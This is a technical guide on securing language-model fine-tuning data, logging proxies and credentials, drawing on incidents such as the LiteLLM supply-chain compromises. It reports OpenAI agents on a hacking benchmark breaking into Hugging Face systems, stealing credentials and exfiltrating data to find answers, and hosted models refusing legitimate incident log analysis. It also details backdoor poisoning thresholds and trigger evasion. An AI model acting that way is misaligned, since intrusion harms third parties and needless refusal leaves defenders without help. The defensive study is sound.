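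Once it had code running on the worker, the intruder took control of the underlying machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. It sent out the results of its commands through Hugging Face's interface and datasets it had created for the purpose. The recovered logs contain about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of them failed.

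The intruder was a group of OpenAI's agents taking an internal evaluation on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions, which they had inferred might be on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

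Hugging Face caught the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. During the investigation, hosted models refused much of the log analysis, and the team turned to GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Forlini says the models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. With GLM-5.2, the staff reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

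The damage to customers was small. The only customer content the intruder opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the benchmark, and Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. The company closed both flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists three responses that worked: replacing credentials in bulk, rebuilding servers instead of repairing them, and using AI to help reconstruct events.

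The attack succeeded without anyone training a model on the malicious dataset. It also shows that banning Python scripts is not enough, since HDF5 is a data format and the first flaw only let the attacker read files. The example company should open each new dataset in a temporary container that has no credentials or network connection and can read only that dataset. A program in the container converts the data to plain rows of text, and the company then deletes the container. There, the HDF5 trick would have found no tokens and the Jinja2 code could not have sent anything out. Hugging Face has a harder job, because its workers must accept almost any dataset from anyone.

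### Structure, secrets and duplicates

Once the data is plain text, a script can check that every row has the expected fields and a plausible length. It should reject rows that contain the model's formatting markers, such as the one that opens the assistant's turn. A user's message that contains this marker could teach the model to accept a forged reply as its own. The script should also reveal invisible characters, because the model can read them.

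When the dataset is for fine-tuning an agent, the most useful output of this script is a list of every command, web address and package name in the rows, with a count of each. If a hundred rows send data to a server that nobody recognises, the server is easy to spot in the list. This check misses an attacker who uses a service the company already trusts, such as by having the agent email a file through the company's own mail system.

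Secrets and personal data need removing because models can memorise them and repeat them to other users. The company's repositories probably contain old API keys, and keys deleted from the current code are still in the project's history. Scanners look for the fixed prefixes of many keys and for long strings that look random. Whoever finds a live key should cancel it as well as delete the row. Personal data often turns up in test files copied from the customer database. Made-up values can replace it without making the example less useful.

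Duplicates make memorisation much worse. In 2022 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. The team should also remove any training row that closely resembles one of its test questions, because otherwise the model would get credit for remembering the answer.

Comparing near-duplicates can also expose poisoning. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned a web-browsing dataset by copying clean rows, adding a hidden element to the web page in each copy and changing the action that followed. They left the clean rows in place, so a search for pairs of rows with almost the same page but different actions would probably have found the poisoned copies. An attacker could avoid this by deleting the originals.

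### How many poisoned rows are enough

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger datasets were safer. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred tokens of gibberish.

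Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although it was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens.

Fine-tuning needed even fewer poisoned rows. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, and raising the number of clean rows from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned rows required. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger. This worked more than 80 percent of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned rows, whether the dataset had 1,000 rows or 100,000.

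Boisvert and colleagues taught agents to send a user's information to an attacker's server, which is more harmful than producing gibberish or German. They added poisoned rows to 4,000 clean examples of a customer-service agent using tools. The backdoor never worked with 40 poisoned rows, worked about 1 percent of the time with 80, and worked 97 percent of the time with 100. In a web-browsing dataset of 45,000 rows, 225 poisoned rows was the smallest number that had any effect, and with 454 the backdoor worked 99 percent of the time. The threshold depends on the task, so no company can assume that a particular number of poisoned rows is safe.

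Minnich and colleagues warned in November 2026 that programming agents face the same danger from poisoned datasets and from poisoned checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's weights. *Kerkoporta* (2026), from the same month, suggests that the attack is harder than the small numbers imply. Its experiments gave programming agents backdoors that worked across different repositories, but a few poisoned examples were not enough to do this reliably in modern models. The result depended on the reasoning in the examples before the malicious action. The training also made the models worse at ordinary tasks, until a round of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, recovered most or all of the lost performance. An outsider who slips rows into a public dataset can write the reasoning but cannot run that extra training, so the victim might notice that the model had got worse.

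Training on clean data afterwards sometimes removes a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned rows at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean rows reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned an already backdoored tool-using model on up to 5,000 clean rows, and the backdoor still worked more than 90 percent of the time. The two results do not really conflict, because the second experiment used much less clean data and half of the original training rows had been poisoned. But a company that starts from a backdoored model cannot rely on its own clean data to remove the backdoor.

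### Outliers and repeated strings

Poisoned rows have something in common, because the model has to learn a link between a trigger and an action. A script can look for such links by computing the lift of every phrase w and action a in the dataset:

lift(w, a) = P(a | w) ÷ P(a)

P(a) is the share of all rows that contain the action, and P(a | w) is its share among the rows that contain the phrase. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 rows contain a request to a certain web address, and only those 100 rows contain a certain sentence. The request appears in 0.1 percent of all rows but in every row with the sentence, so the lift, P(a | w) / P(a), is 1,000. Ordinary data also contains many harmless pairs with a high lift, such as a library's name and the address of its manual, so a person has to review the list, starting with the actions that could do harm.

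Another common check is to search for strange text, such as a random string that occurs in many rows and nowhere else. But attackers have less reason to use strange triggers than natural-sounding ones. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5 percent of the rows with either a trigger made of random identifiers or one that read like a paragraph about web accessibility. With triggers of about 100 tokens, the random one worked 8 percent of the time and the natural one 98 percent.

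A trigger does not always depend on a particular string. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that repaired security flaws correctly in ordinary projects but added an extra line when the code came from the Linux kernel. They recognised the kernel from its file paths and coding style. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that poisoned text could state the rule linking trigger and command, as an ordinary document might. This worked better than showing the model examples of the behaviour and was harder to filter out.

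Guardrail models, which classify text as harmful or harmless, can miss most poisoned rows. Boisvert and colleagues tried four of them on their poisoned datasets, and none caught more than 8 percent of the poisoned rows. The one that caught the most also flagged 52 percent of the clean customer-service rows, apparently because they contained addresses and card numbers. Sending data to a server is often legitimate, so a guardrail model has little basis for classifying it as harmful unless it compares the action with what the user asked for.

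Guardrail models can detect poison better when it includes an explicit instruction. Many companies make training data by recording how a strong model, the teacher, works through tasks. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in the web pages and tools that a teacher used, so that the teacher itself produced the poisoned rows. One guardrail model caught 69 percent of the poisoned rows in the web-browsing data without flagging any clean ones. It missed more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned rows, which exceeds the number that had some effect in the direct attack. In one setting, the smaller models obeyed these hidden instructions 17 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 100 percent afterwards. In the other, the rate rose from 41 to 92 percent.

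### What reviewers can catch

People can judge whether an action fits a request, but they can read only a sample. If the company's reviewers read a random 1,000 of the 100,000 rows, they have a 99 percent chance of missing any given poisoned row. With 250 poisoned rows, the chance of missing them all is about 0.99^250, or 8 percent.

Reviewers may also fail to recognise a poisoned row when they see one. If f is the share of rows they read, r the chance that they recognise a poisoned row and k the number of poisoned rows, then

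chance of catching nothing = (1 − f × r)^k

The table shows results for a sample of 1,000. The second and third rows are closer to the numbers that were enough for fine-tuning.

| Poisoned rows among 100,000 | Reviewers recognise every one | Reviewers recognise one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 50 | 61% | 90% |

A bigger sample would hardly be practical. The company would need to read about 5,800 rows to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of 50 poisoned ones. Reading even 1,000 rows would take one person 500 hours, or about three months.

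The company can greatly improve its chance of finding poisoned rows by reading mostly the rows it has least reason to trust. If all 50 poisoned rows are in the public dataset of 20,000, a sample of 1,000 from that dataset has an 8 percent chance of missing them all, instead of 61 percent. The company should still read a smaller sample from its own repositories, since contractors and outside contributors may have written some of that code.

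Teams usually guess r, but they can measure it. A colleague writes 20 poisoned rows, hides them in the sample and counts how many the reviewers report. If they report four, the right-hand column of the table applies. The colleague then has to remove all 20 before training.

After the checks, a named person who did not assemble the dataset should approve it. The approval should include the hash of the final version, the results of each check and any problems that the team decided to accept. The training software should refuse any dataset whose hash has not been approved, because someone could otherwise add rows after the review.

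### When harmless data does harm

A dataset can pass all these checks and still make the model less safe. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a popular collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from about 5 to 32 percent. Fine-tuning on such data strengthens the model's tendency to answer without reinforcing when it should refuse.

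Some harmless rows weaken a model's safety more than others when used for fine-tuning. In 2025, Zihan Guan and colleagues selected the 100 rows of ordinary datasets with the most unusual influence on training, and found that fine-tuning on those alone severely weakened models' safety. Openly harmful rows can also remove a model's refusals in small numbers. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which ten were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

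Code deserves particular attention. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The example company's old code surely has some flaws, but a few careless commits are unlikely to have the same effect, because every training example in that experiment contained flawed code.

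Model-generated data can also pass on traits that readers could not detect in it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Numbers from a model with harmful tendencies passed on those tendencies too, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

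The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same original model. Small adjustments to the same starting weights tend to change the models in similar ways, and the numbers contain enough trace of the teacher's adjustment for training to reproduce it in the student. The record of a dataset's origin should therefore name the model that generated it. If the company uses an earlier version of its own agent as the teacher, it should test the teacher as carefully as the student.

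### Comparing the model before and after

The company cannot answer these questions from the data alone, so it has to compare the original and fine-tuned models using the same prompts and settings. The tests should cover the intended task, general abilities, dangerous requests that the model should refuse, and harmless requests that it should answer. For a programming agent, the dangerous requests should include destructive commands and attempts to send files outside the company.

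Both models answer the same requests, so only the requests where they differ help to compare them. Suppose that out of 500 dangerous requests, the fine-tuned model alone complies with 12 and the original alone complies with 3. If fine-tuning had made no difference, either model would be equally likely to be the one that complied in each of these 15 cases. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would then happen about 3.5 percent of the time, so the company should take the decline in refusals seriously. It can find out which data source is responsible by fine-tuning the original again, leaving out one source at a time.

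Souly and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the original, one fine-tuned on 1,000 clean rows, and one fine-tuned on 1,000 rows, 100 of them poisoned. Each figure comes from 100 questions.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned on clean rows | Fine-tuned on partly poisoned rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions answered correctly | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| Hard science questions answered correctly | 84% | 41% | 54% |
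| Everyday physical reasoning answered correctly | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The poisoned model scored higher than the clean one on all three knowledge tests, even though it complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. A company choosing between the two on these scores would have picked the poisoned one. Both models' scores declined after fine-tuning, partly because they often failed to answer with the letter of an option. Boisvert and colleagues also found that their poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data.

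This kind of comparison is therefore good at revealing lost abilities, weakened refusals and excessive caution, which all appear in ordinary use, but poor at revealing backdoors. To look for those, the company also needs to compare token probabilities, a method that found traces of most planted backdoors in small models.

### Fine-tuning through a provider

Some providers of closed models also offer fine-tuning. The customer uploads a dataset, and the provider trains a private version of the model and gives the customer a new model name to use in its requests. The weights stay with the provider. The example company would use this method if it fine-tuned its support model on old customer conversations.

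The checks on the data stay the same, but they have to be finished before the upload. Otherwise, a password or customer's address left in the data would reach the provider as well as the model. The risk of loading a malicious file moves to the provider, which has to open files from many customers, as Hugging Face's workers do. A provider may also screen uploads for harmful content, which can stop crude attempts to remove refusals, but the trials with guardrail models suggest that screening would miss a carefully made backdoor.

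The customer has much less control over the training itself. Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned rows to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests than they needed for Llama. They could not establish why, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models. They could change the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights. Raising it from the lowest to the highest value they tried reduced the number of poisoned rows needed for the German backdoor from 90 to 20. A customer who raises the learning rate to get faster results therefore also makes it easier for a few poisoned rows to take effect.

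After training, the customer can compare the replies of the original and fine-tuned models, and their token probabilities if the provider returns them, but cannot compare their weights or keep a copy of the fine-tuned model. When the provider retires the original model, it normally retires the fine-tuned version too, so the customer should keep the approved dataset and the tests for use with a newer model.

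## What should be logged between applications and the model?

A poisoned row or a hidden trigger can get past every check a team runs before deploying a model. After deployment, the best evidence of what happened is the model's input and output text. An organisation can record both at a proxy, a server through which its applications send requests to models. Vendors sell these proxies as LLM gateways or AI gateways.

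The example company could add logging code to each application instead, but every team would have to write it correctly, and an intruder in an application could switch the logging off. One proxy can cover both of the company's models because it can forward requests to an outside provider or to the company's own servers.

### One request through a proxy

Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is, and the support software needs a draft reply.

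1. The support software sends the prompt to the proxy with a key that the company issued to that application. The proxy looks up the key and refuses the request if the key is not valid.
2. The proxy checks the request against the company's policy. It confirms that this application may use this model and has not spent its budget, and it scans the prompt for things that should not leave the company, such as passwords. It can then allow the request, mask part of it or refuse it.
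3. The proxy replaces the application's key with the provider's key and forwards the request. The support software never holds the provider's key.
4. The reply comes back through the proxy, which scans it too. Providers often send a reply a few words at a time. If the proxy passes each piece on immediately, it cannot take back a forbidden sentence that it has half delivered. Holding the reply until it is complete makes the user wait longer.
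5. The proxy writes a record of the exchange. It also records the requests it refused, which may be the first sign of an attack.

The company has to decide what the proxy does when it cannot reach the log store. An hour of the support model's records takes only about 50 megabytes, so the proxy can keep them on its own disk and send them later. The company may prefer to stop the programming agent, because it can do more damage unrecorded than a support model that drafts replies.

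### What a record should contain

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and many monitoring products can read its records. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to most of the fields an investigator needs. The table lists these fields with an invented record from the example company.

| Field | OpenTelemetry name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end of the span (one recorded step) | 3 December 2026, 09:14:07 to 09:14:10 UTC |
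| Trace identifier | `trace_id` | 4b1f…c07e |
| Application | `service.name` | support-drafts |
| Caller | `user.id` | Customer code c-90417 |
| Model requested | `gen_ai.request.model` | Dated version approved in October |
| Model that answered | `gen_ai.response.model` | Same version |
| Prompt | `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages` | Standing instructions, version 31; customer asks where order 48213 is |
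| Retrieved material | `gen_ai.data_source.id` | Delivery policy, version 12, with the passage used |
| Output | `gen_ai.output.messages` | Draft telling the customer to expect the parcel on Friday |
| Tool calls | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Order lookup for 48213, one row returned |
| Token counts | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | 1,140 in, 162 out |
| Policy decision | The company's own field | Allowed; one phone number masked |

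The second model name is only what the host reports, so the host could still have substituted a different model. A team that wants to rerun requests later should also store the temperature and other settings.

Each step that follows from a customer's question has its own record, and all these records carry the same trace identifier. In this example, the first call to the model returned a request for the order lookup, the support software ran the lookup, and a second call produced the draft.

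Software that follows the conventions does not store prompts or replies unless someone turns that setting on. A team that never checks it may discover after an incident that six months of logs contain token counts but no text.

### What an investigator can reconstruct

Suppose a customer reports that a reply contained a stranger's address. An investigator searches the logged outputs for that address and finds the record. The trace identifier leads to the earlier steps: a complaint with a hidden instruction, a lookup of somebody else's order, and a policy check that allowed both. The investigator can then search all other prompts for the same instruction, which gives the company a list of the customers it has to notify. Without the text of the prompts and outputs, the investigator would know only that the support software had made a call of ordinary length to the model.

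Records also help with problems that emerge slowly. If customers start complaining about refunds that the company never offers, staff can compare drafts from before and after the model version last changed. They can also run old prompts through a new version before switching to it.

The proxy records the model's draft, which a person or another program may edit before it reaches the customer. The support software should therefore store the final reply under the same trace identifier. In a dispute like Air Canada's, a tribunal will want to know what the customer read.

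### What the records miss

A proxy can record only the traffic that passes through it. A programmer may paste code into a personal account with another provider, or use an old API key that still works. The company can prevent much of this by giving provider keys only to the proxy and by blocking other machines' connections to providers. It can also compare its records with the provider's bill, although the bill would not include calls from a personal account. At about 1,300 tokens a call, the support model uses 260 million tokens a day. If the provider bills for 267 million, somebody may have made about 5,400 calls that the proxy did not record.

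The proxy also cannot record what happens inside the provider, such as a system prompt that the host adds. Some providers run tools such as web search on their own machines, so the model's input may include a page that does not appear in the company's records.

For an agent, the biggest gap in the proxy's log is what each command did. When the programming agent issues a command to run the tests, the proxy records the command and, with the next call, whatever output the software returns to the model. A test script could copy a file to another server without printing anything. Evidence of that copying can come only from the machine that ran the script or the network it used.

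### The provider's own logs

Providers keep logs too, but customers often have to switch on the useful ones. On Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from many developers, logging of prompts and replies is off by default. Amazon's general audit log still records which account called which model and when, but not the text. Microsoft Azure customers have to turn on diagnostic logs for OpenAI models, and these also leave out the text. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and replies for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but customers cannot search these records.

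A provider's log can include calls that bypassed the proxy using the company's own key, and an intruder who controls the proxy cannot easily alter it. It usually does not show which employee or customer made a call, because the provider sees only the proxy's key. The company therefore needs both the provider's log and the proxy's, and should test them by sending a recognisable request and checking that it appears in each. If the company runs the model on its own machines, it also has to check the inference server's settings, because no provider is keeping a second log.

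### What storage costs

A record of one support call, including its text, takes up about 6 KB. At 200,000 calls a day, that is 1.2 GB a day, or about 220 GB in six months. Cloud storage typically costs around two cents per gigabyte per month, so keeping six months of records would cost the company about $5 a month. Searchable log services charge more, but even at 50 cents per gigabyte ingested, the bill would be about $18 a month.

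An agent can produce far more. Its software typically sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so a proxy that stores each prompt in full stores the first step again and again. If each step adds s kilobytes and a task takes n steps, then

total stored = s × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

If each step adds 8 KB of text and the proxy stores the full text so far at every step, a 100-step task takes up about 40 MB. At 1,000 tasks a day, that is more than 7 terabytes in six months. If the proxy stores only the new text at each step, with a hash of everything before it, a task takes up about 0.8 MB and six months of records take up about 146 GB.

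### Full text or something less

For most companies, the stronger objection to storing everything is privacy. The support model's records amount to a second copy of what customers have written, including their addresses and sometimes their illnesses or debts. An intruder who reached the log store would get months of these messages at once. The programming agent's records would also let managers read everything programmers had asked it.

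The full text is worth keeping because nobody knows in advance which part will matter. A hidden instruction looks like any other sentence until someone recognises it. If a company has stored only token counts, it also cannot tell a customer what it leaked.

Redaction software removes personal data before the proxy writes the record, but it misses some. If one in ten of 200,000 daily calls contains an address and the software catches 95 percent of them, it will miss 1,000 addresses a day. Redaction can also remove evidence that an investigator needs. If the software replaces every address with the word "address", an investigator cannot tell whether a reply contained the customer's own address or a stranger's.

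A better method replaces each address with a code, using the same code each time that address appears. The company should compute the codes with a secret key. An ordinary hash is not enough for something like a phone number, because one graphics card can hash all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers within seconds.

Logging the text of only a sample of calls, such as 1 percent, is enough to measure the quality of replies, but it can easily miss a rare attack.

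Keeping the text for a short time is usually the best compromise, as long as the company can extend the period when it suspects an incident. The example company could keep the full text for 30 days and everything else for six months, which would take about 60 GB. If its filters flag a request, it could keep the text for six months too. Any legal minimum for log retention would override these periods.

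### Protecting the records

An intruder who can edit the log can remove the evidence of the intrusion. One defence is a hash chain, in which each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. If someone changes record 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An intruder who controls the whole store could recompute the chain, so the system has to regularly copy the latest hash to a place the intruder cannot reach. If it does this every five minutes, an intruder could rewrite only about the last 700 support calls undetected.

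Many cloud services also offer write-once storage, where nobody can delete a file before a set date. This is a problem when a customer has a legal right to have their data deleted. The company can encrypt each customer's text with a separate key and destroy that key on request. The hash chain remains valid because it covers the encrypted text. The company should ask its lawyers whether the regulator accepts this as deletion.

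Even with these measures, a compromised proxy can write false records, which the chain will then preserve. The provider's bill and the applications' own counts are useful for checking the records because the proxy does not produce them.

The logs also need protection from the company's own staff. Support managers may need statistics every day, but few people need to read customers' messages. The company can require a second person's approval before anyone opens them, limit that access to a few hours and one set of trace identifiers, and record every search. Someone outside the team that reads the logs should review these searches.

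Logs can also leak the proxy's secrets. On 18 March 2026 LiteLLM, which makes one of the most popular open-source proxies, reported a bug affecting customers who had written their own filters. If a filter returned the whole request, LiteLLM could write the caller's API key in plain text to its spending logs. The key could also appear in OpenTelemetry traces, where anyone with access to the monitoring system could read it. LiteLLM listed the duration of the problem as unknown. A safer design logs only the fields on an approved list, which keeps out new kinds of secrets even if nobody anticipated them.

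### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

Six days later, attackers used LiteLLM to steal credentials on a much larger scale. The software gives applications a single interface to more than 100 model providers. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that LiteLLM is present in about a third of the cloud environments in data from the security company Wiz.

The attack began with Trivy, a program made by Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. According to The Hacker News (2026), attackers kept their access to Aqua's systems because the company had not replaced all of its exposed credentials, and on 19 March they published a malicious version of Trivy. LiteLLM's automated build ran Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that every step of the build shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for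 publishing releases. Trivy could therefore read those credentials, although it did not need them. They included the token for PyPI, the main download site for Python packages.

On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, followed thirteen minutes later by version 1.82.8. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, the malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy, while 1.82.8 contained an extra file that ran the code whenever Python started on the machine, even during installation. Both versions collected cloud credentials, server login keys and settings files, which often contain model API keys, and sent them to the attackers. A bug in 1.82.8 also made the code keep starting new copies of itself, which exposed the attack.

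The malware did not reach LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the proxy and the software it needs. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the image uses fixed versions of its components, so it did not include the compromised packages. Luck may also have played a part, because the credentials for publishing Docker images were in the same build environment as the PyPI token.

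Estimates of how long the two versions were available differ widely. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI also puts the first report of malware 79 minutes after the upload, which is half an hour after FutureSearch says PyPI had blocked both versions. PyPI runs the site, so its figures probably deserve more weight. A company checking its own machines can avoid the question by following LiteLLM's advice to treat any installation between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day as suspect.

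Many of those affected had never chosen to install LiteLLM. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on it, and 88 percent of them allowed the malicious versions. Installing one of these packages could also install the malware.

The number of victims is even less certain than the number of downloads. In August 2026 Hudson Rock (2026), a security company, described a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data, containing 433,909 files. It traced 118,829 of the captures from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. Another company, CloudSEK, linked a similar set of files to more than 2,500 organisations, but The Hacker News stresses that this is not a count of victims. A match suggests whose data the attackers took, but does not establish that anyone used it. GitGuardian (2026) reports that many of the files contain working passwords but nothing that identifies their owner, so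 nobody can warn the organisations.

Mercor, a company that helps AI developers obtain training data, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Otto (2026), in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, reports more than 1,000 compromised organisations across the whole campaign by TeamPCP, the group blamed for both the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks. Hudson Rock found more for LiteLLM alone, perhaps because the two counts use different standards of proof. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that Australian police charged two alleged members of the group on 26 August.

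The archive surfaced almost five months after the theft. The FBI had warned in July that criminals would probably use the stolen credentials long after the original attack. By August, a company that deleted all its records after 30 days could no longer compare its calls with the provider's April bill. That is a good reason to keep at least the token counts longer than the text.

### A second compromise and two flaws

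After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its build and began replacing long-lived publishing credentials with temporary ones. In October, an intruder bypassed these measures by taking over the account that controlled the build.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces this to a configuration file that someone at LiteLLM accidentally published in May, which contained the master key to an internal tool for running agents. The team removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October an intruder used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token with the organisation owner's full permissions. The intruder then stole two engineers' tokens and pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the code. On 21 October the intruder used one token to request a release and another to approve it. Approval normally required a device in LiteLLM's office,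 but the team had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to publish more often.

LiteLLM's own pipeline therefore built, signed and published the malicious version, 1.107.0, so a valid signature would have falsely reassured customers. This time the malware also reached the Docker images customers get when they request the latest version. LiteLLM froze the PyPI release after about 1 hour and 45 minutes and removed the images about an hour later.

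*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach. As of late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

Some proxies are open to attackers even without a malicious release. Wiz found that 9.6 percent of the 3,074 LiteLLM proxies it examined on the public internet accepted the default master key or required no key. Shriki also describes an authentication flaw, CVE-2026-59822, which let callers without a valid key reach tools connected to the proxy. Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of proxies and saw attackers exploit it. LiteLLM has released a fix.

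Attackers exploited another flaw, CVE-2026-42208, within days of its disclosure in April. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that they used it to read sensitive tables in the proxy's database. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including 1.82.6, which LiteLLM had recommended as safe after the March attack. Companies that went back to 1.82.6 to avoid the malware were exposed to this flaw if they stayed on that version.

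PyPI recommends pinning the exact version and hash of every package and waiting a few days before installing a new one. A three-day wait would have avoided all three malicious releases, since each was gone within hours. PyPI adds that security fixes should be exempt from the wait, so someone has to read the announcements and decide which releases are urgent.

### Secrets in one place

All the traffic passes through the proxy, which is why it can log that traffic and why it holds the keys to every provider. GitGuardian quotes Deepak Gupta's description of an AI gateway as "a vault of other people's keys", and cites Microsoft's finding that the October malware queried the LiteLLM database where those keys are kept. An intruder in one of the company's applications would get that application's key and the data it handles, while an intruder in the proxy could get every provider key and read all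 the traffic. If the proxy can read its old logs, the intruder would also get months of past conversations.

For a company with fifty applications, a proxy is probably still safer than fifty separate sets of keys and logs. The choice is closer for the example company, which has only two applications. It can reduce the risk by running a separate proxy for each model, so that an intruder who gets in through the programming agent finds no customer messages. Neither proxy should accept connections from the public internet. Each should be able to add records to the log store but not read or delete them. Each should also fetch its provider key from a secrets manager at startup instead of keeping it in its own database.

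The company also needs a list of every credential that each proxy can reach, with the name of someone who can revoke each one. Staff should practise replacing all of them in one afternoon and confirm that the old ones no longer work. In May, LiteLLM's staff identified the exposed master key as one to revoke, but it still worked in October.

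## Who may call the model, and what may the model reach?

Access to a good model is worth money, and a thief can get it by copying an API key, without stealing the weights or breaking into the host. Credentials also determine how much harm a model can do, because an agent uses somebody's permissions when it deletes a file or opens a customer's record.

### Person, application and agent

When a programmer at the example company asks the agent to repair a failing test, the company must distinguish three identities. The programmer's login carries the rights that go with their job. The application accepts the request and calls the model with its own credentials. The agent is the model working on this one task, choosing which files to open and which commands to run.

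Many systems give the agent no identity of its own, so it uses either the programmer's login or the application's account. If it deletes a folder using the programmer's login, the records will show that the programmer deleted it, and nobody can tell which of them did. If it uses the application's account, which needs enough rights for everybody's tasks, a trainee's agent could open code that only the payroll team should see.

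It is better to give each task its own identity, linked to the programmer who started it and the application that runs it. The company can then stop one task without locking out the programmer or shutting down the application.

### How an API key works and fails

Most applications still identify themselves to a model's host with an API key.

1. An employee signs in to the host's website and creates a key, which the host links to the account that will pay.
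2. The employee copies the key into the application's settings.
3. The application sends the key with every request.
4. The host looks up the key, checks that nobody has cancelled it, runs the model and charges the account.

An attacker has no realistic chance of guessing a key. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed against people it accuses of reselling stolen access, a key for its Azure service is a string of 52 random letters and digits. But the host checks only the string, so a copy works as well as the original, usually from any computer, until someone cancels the key.

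The same key may also be copied to several places, such as a programmer's laptop, a build server, a chat message and an old version of the code. Microsoft describes criminals who write tools to search code repositories for keys. Keys are the default for most Azure services, but Microsoft advises customers to switch to another method for serious use.

### Replacing the key with a short-lived token

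The usual alternative is workload identity federation. The application proves its identity and receives a temporary token, so it doesn't need to store a permanent secret.

1. An administrator tells the model's host which identity system to trust and which application may use which model.
2. The platform that runs the application, such as a cloud service, gives it a signed statement of its identity, valid for a few minutes.
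3. The application sends this statement to the host's token service.
4. The token service verifies the signature with the platform's public key. It also checks the expiry time, the intended recipient and the administrator's rule.
5. The token service returns an access token, which typically lasts about an hour.
6. The application sends the token with its requests and fetches a new one before it expires.

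A thief who copies the token can use it for the rest of the hour. But an intruder who controls the application's machine can keep requesting new tokens until the intrusion ends. Federation therefore mainly protects against copies that leak elsewhere, and many thefts begin with such a leak.

The large cloud companies support this method. If a host accepts only keys, the organisation's proxy can hold the key and issue short-lived tokens to its applications.

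### The trade in stolen access

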